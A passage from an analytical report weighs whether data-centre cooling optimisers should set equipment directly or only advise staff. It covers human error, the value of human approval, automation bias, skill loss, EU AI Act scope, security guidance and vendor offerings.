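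Suppliers and operators give different accounts of how much operators trust their data. *The Vendor Perspective*, the Uptime Institute's 2026 summary of a survey of suppliers and engineering firms, reports that three in four of the 450 respondents had at least some customers who hesitated to use AI because of concerns about data. Yet in the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, more than 90% of operators on average were mostly or very confident in their operational data. Both findings could be true. Staff can check an odd reading in person, so data that are good enough for them may not be good enough for software that acts on the readings.

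Some of the distrust may come from confusing different kinds of AI. Talib (2025), in *AI in data*, argues that operators fear "hallucination", the invention of false information by language models, even in software that only predicts temperatures and adjusts chillers. The distinction is fair, but it shouldn't reassure operators much, because a cooling model can still be badly wrong about unfamiliar settings. Even Talib, who defends the technology, recommends that people validate an AI system's actions before it controls physical equipment.

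### The case for more automation

Without an optimiser, people run the plant, and they make mistakes. In the outage analysis by Donnellan and colleagues, 92% of 220 respondents said human error had contributed to their significant outages, and about three in ten called it a major contributor. When asked how people had contributed, 59% of 199 respondents chose staff failing to follow procedures, and 36% chose faulty processes or procedures. In the 2026 survey, 89% of respondents who had suffered a damaging outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it, up from 80% in 2024.

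Staffing is unlikely to improve soon. In the same survey, 53% of operators said they had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and 34% reported a shortage of mechanical skills. Night shifts are especially vulnerable to short staffing, as in Microsoft's Sydney outage, when only three people on site could reset the chillers. Software can monitor thousands of sensors as closely at night as during the day, and it doesn't skip a step when two alarms sound together.

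Advisory mode doesn't solve this problem, because it adds work for the same few people. It also saves less than direct control, as the Frontier example showed. If direct control also prevented more outages than it caused, the operator would have both greater savings and fewer outages, so the break-even calculation would no longer matter.

That last step is the argument's weak point. Most of the human errors in these surveys were probably not badly chosen setpoints. In late 2025, for example, a procedural error during cooling-system maintenance led to a chiller failure at a CyrusOne data centre, which caused an 11-hour outage at the derivatives exchange CME. Better setpoints would not have prevented the mistake. The surveys also cover network and software failures, and the Uptime Institute treats human error as a contributing factor, not a root cause. The 92% is therefore not the share of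 outages that automation could prevent.

The figures on human error support automating emergency responses more than automating the search for efficient settings. A controller that restarts chillers after a voltage dip or sheds load when a hall warms quickly would have helped in Sydney, and neither task needs a learned model. Operators seem to make a similar distinction between automation and AI. In the outage analysis, 36% of 382 respondents named automation and controls among their most effective investments in resilience over the past three years, and 42% of 381 planned to spend more on them in 2026. But the share of operators who expected AI to reduce human error fell from 51% in 2025 to 40% in 2026.

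### Whether approving each setting makes it safer

Human approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer can recognise a bad setting. Suppose an optimiser at the large site proposes new settings every ten minutes, or about 52,600 times a year. Suppose also that one proposal in 100,000 would cause a $20 million outage, and that automatic limits stop 95% of those. The reviewer would then see one dangerous proposal every 38 years on average, among about two million harmless ones.

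On average, those dangerous proposals would cost about $526,000 a year if nobody caught them. Reviewers who caught half would save $263,000, which only offsets the energy savings lost by staying in advisory mode in the second row of the break-even table. At two minutes a review and $60 an hour, the reviews would cost another $105,000, so reviewers would have to catch about 70% of the dangerous settings to break even. All these inputs are invented, and a higher rate of dangerous proposals or a lower cost of reviewing would favour review. The result also depends heavily on how well reviewers notice dangerous settings when they almost never see one.

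Evidence from other fields suggests that operators are poor at noticing when an automated system is wrong. Weinschenk (2026), in *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands*, describes automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement. In a University of Western Australia study, pilots who trusted AI more were slower to override automated systems, even when aircraft were at risk of collision. Weinschenk adds that the bias can increase when the software explains its output in words, so explanations, the usual remedy for opaque models, may make the problem worse.

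Human approval failed to prevent harm in two incidents in March 2026, though neither involved cooling. In each, an AI system gave advice and a person made the change. Weinschenk reports that an engineer at Meta followed an AI system's technical advice without checking it properly and exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. An Amazon engineer applied inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated source, and an outage followed.

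The problem is older than AI. Weinschenk cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where staff trusted a faulty panel light instead of checking the equipment. Data-centre managers also told Weinschenk about staff who were so focused on scanning QR codes for an inventory or checklist that they missed visible fuel and coolant leaks. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a screen full of proposals to approve could distract staff from the equipment.

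A reviewer helps when they know something the software doesn't. A technician may know that a colleague is about to shut down a pump for repairs, or that builders have taken the second cooling system out of service, as at Google's site in the Netherlands. The software may have no sensor for either. If staff reviewed only the first use of an unfamiliar setting and any change while equipment is under repair, they would keep most of this benefit with far fewer approvals, and could spend several minutes on each one instead of a few seconds.

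Requiring staff approval is also a sensible stage before direct control. Smolaks writes that advisory functions can build operators' confidence in the software's decisions. They do this best if the operator logs which proposals staff rejected and whether the staff were right. If the log contains no justified rejections after six months, approval may have become a formality, or the weather may have been too mild to test the software.

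### Loss of skill

Staff who rarely run a plant by hand get worse at it, and they may have to take over when conditions are already bad. Weinschenk describes a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in which doctors who used AI became significantly worse over three months at detecting abnormalities without it. A review of research in medicine also found that AI support may weaken diagnostic reasoning. Weinschenk says there is little direct research in data centres, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

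Doctors in such studies use AI for the same task they must later do alone. Data-centre staff, by contrast, don't usually choose setpoints every few minutes even without an optimiser, because the building management system sets them by rule. The skill most at risk is probably using alarms, noises and temperatures to work out why a hall is warming. New staff may never develop it. Weinschenk warns that companies can use AI to train recruits quickly for narrow tasks, leaving only a few experts who understand the whole plant.

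This is a good reason for regular practice, but a weaker one for withholding direct control, because staff who approve proposals all day don't practise diagnosis either. Weinschenk recommends running manual drills for all staff and involving junior staff in writing procedures. An operator could combine the drills with tests of the fallback controller to check whether both the staff and the equipment can cope when the optimiser is off.

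### Whether the EU AI Act covers an optimiser

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including requirements for risk management, documentation and human oversight. One high-risk category covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would narrow this category considerably, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A system would qualify only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and a government has designated the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

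The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the "mere consequences of a malfunction" can be enough for a component to qualify.

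An optimiser that only saves energy therefore probably isn't high-risk, provided that independent controls keep the hall safe when it fails. The European Commission gives no example about cooling, but its draft examples point the same way:

| System | High-risk in the draft guidelines? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
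| Adjusting traffic lights from live road data | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Optimising a network or predicting its load | No | It has no direct safety function |
| Optimising an electricity grid by forecasting demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems still work independently |

A different design could change the answer. An optimiser's failure would be much more dangerous if it could disable emergency cooling, or if the local controllers had no safe mode of their own. Under the draft guidelines, controlling another system that performs a safety function is also a safety function. AI that shuts down servers to stop a hall from overheating is meant to prevent damage, so it would be closer to the high-risk category than AI that adjusts fan speeds. Separating the optimiser from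 the safety equipment is therefore good engineering, and it strengthens the argument that the high-risk rules don't apply.

The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for this high-risk category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. Software built into a chiller may instead fall under the EU's machinery rules, which will include relevant AI requirements from 2 August 2028, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

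These rules can't explain much of the caution in the surveys. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, they probably won't cover most energy optimisers, and the surveys include operators outside Europe, where the Act usually doesn't affect how they cool a building.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

Official security advice gives operators another reason to go slowly. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia and other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as a data centre's local controllers and building management system.

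Under the voluntary guidance, operators should understand the particular risks of AI, check that a use is worth those risks, set up governance and continuous testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safes. None of this rules out direct control. An operator could meet most of these aims with limits at the plant, live monitoring, a tested fallback controller and staff who can switch the optimiser off. But these measures take money and skilled engineers, and an operator that only connected a vendor's cloud service to its chillers would fall well short of the guidance.

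### What vendors sell and operators use in 2026

Operators who want direct control can already buy it. Smolaks names Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics as companies whose products can set cooling equipment automatically. In the Uptime Institute's January and February 2026 survey of vendors, 37% of 422 respondents offered AI features and another 25% were developing them. Of the 126 that described what their AI supported, 40% chose cooling optimisation, which tied with energy management as the most common answer. The survey did not distinguish products that control equipment from those that only make recommendations.

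Vendors don't expect customers to hand over control soon. Of 341 respondents asked how customers would use AI in a year's time, the largest group (37%) expected them to combine it with human intervention for most decisions. Fewer than one in ten expected customers to rely on AI alone for most decisions. Vendors that offered no AI features gave low demand as one of their two most common reasons for not doing so. Even so, the Uptime Institute titled a June 2026 article *Vendors are unreasonably optimistic about AI in operations*.

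Vigilent, which has sold machine-learning controls for cooling since 2008, says its product has never caused an outage, according to Smolaks. The company credits safeguards that provide full cooling if the AI has a problem. The claim would be more convincing with the number of sites, how long each had run and an independent check of their outages. A similar safeguard at AWS's Tokyo data centre failed in part of the building.

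Among large operators, Google has let software control cooling directly since 2018 at the latest, and Meta has let it set airflow since 2021. Others keep people in charge. Compass Datacenters, a US developer, has human experts validate recommendations before they reach a customer, according to Data Centre Magazine. The Uptime Institute predicted that in 2026 AI automation would move gradually from pilots into daily operations, including some automatic control, with people still involved.

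Smolaks writes that cloud and colocation companies lead the most advanced pilots partly because they can repeat a success across many sites. Suppose it costs $2 million to develop, connect and test an optimiser. An operator that saves $71,000 a year at a single site with 10 MW of computing would need 28 years to recover the money. A company with 50 such sites would recover it in about seven months if the same software worked at all of them. In practice it would have to spend more because every plant is different, but it would still recover its money much sooner than the single-site operator.

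A small operator can avoid most of the development cost by buying a product, but still has to test it on its own plant. Smolaks notes that some products can both advise and control, so the operator can start with advice and switch to direct control later without replacing the software. It could switch over a few air handlers first, as in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, and leave the rest under conventional control until the results justify switching more.
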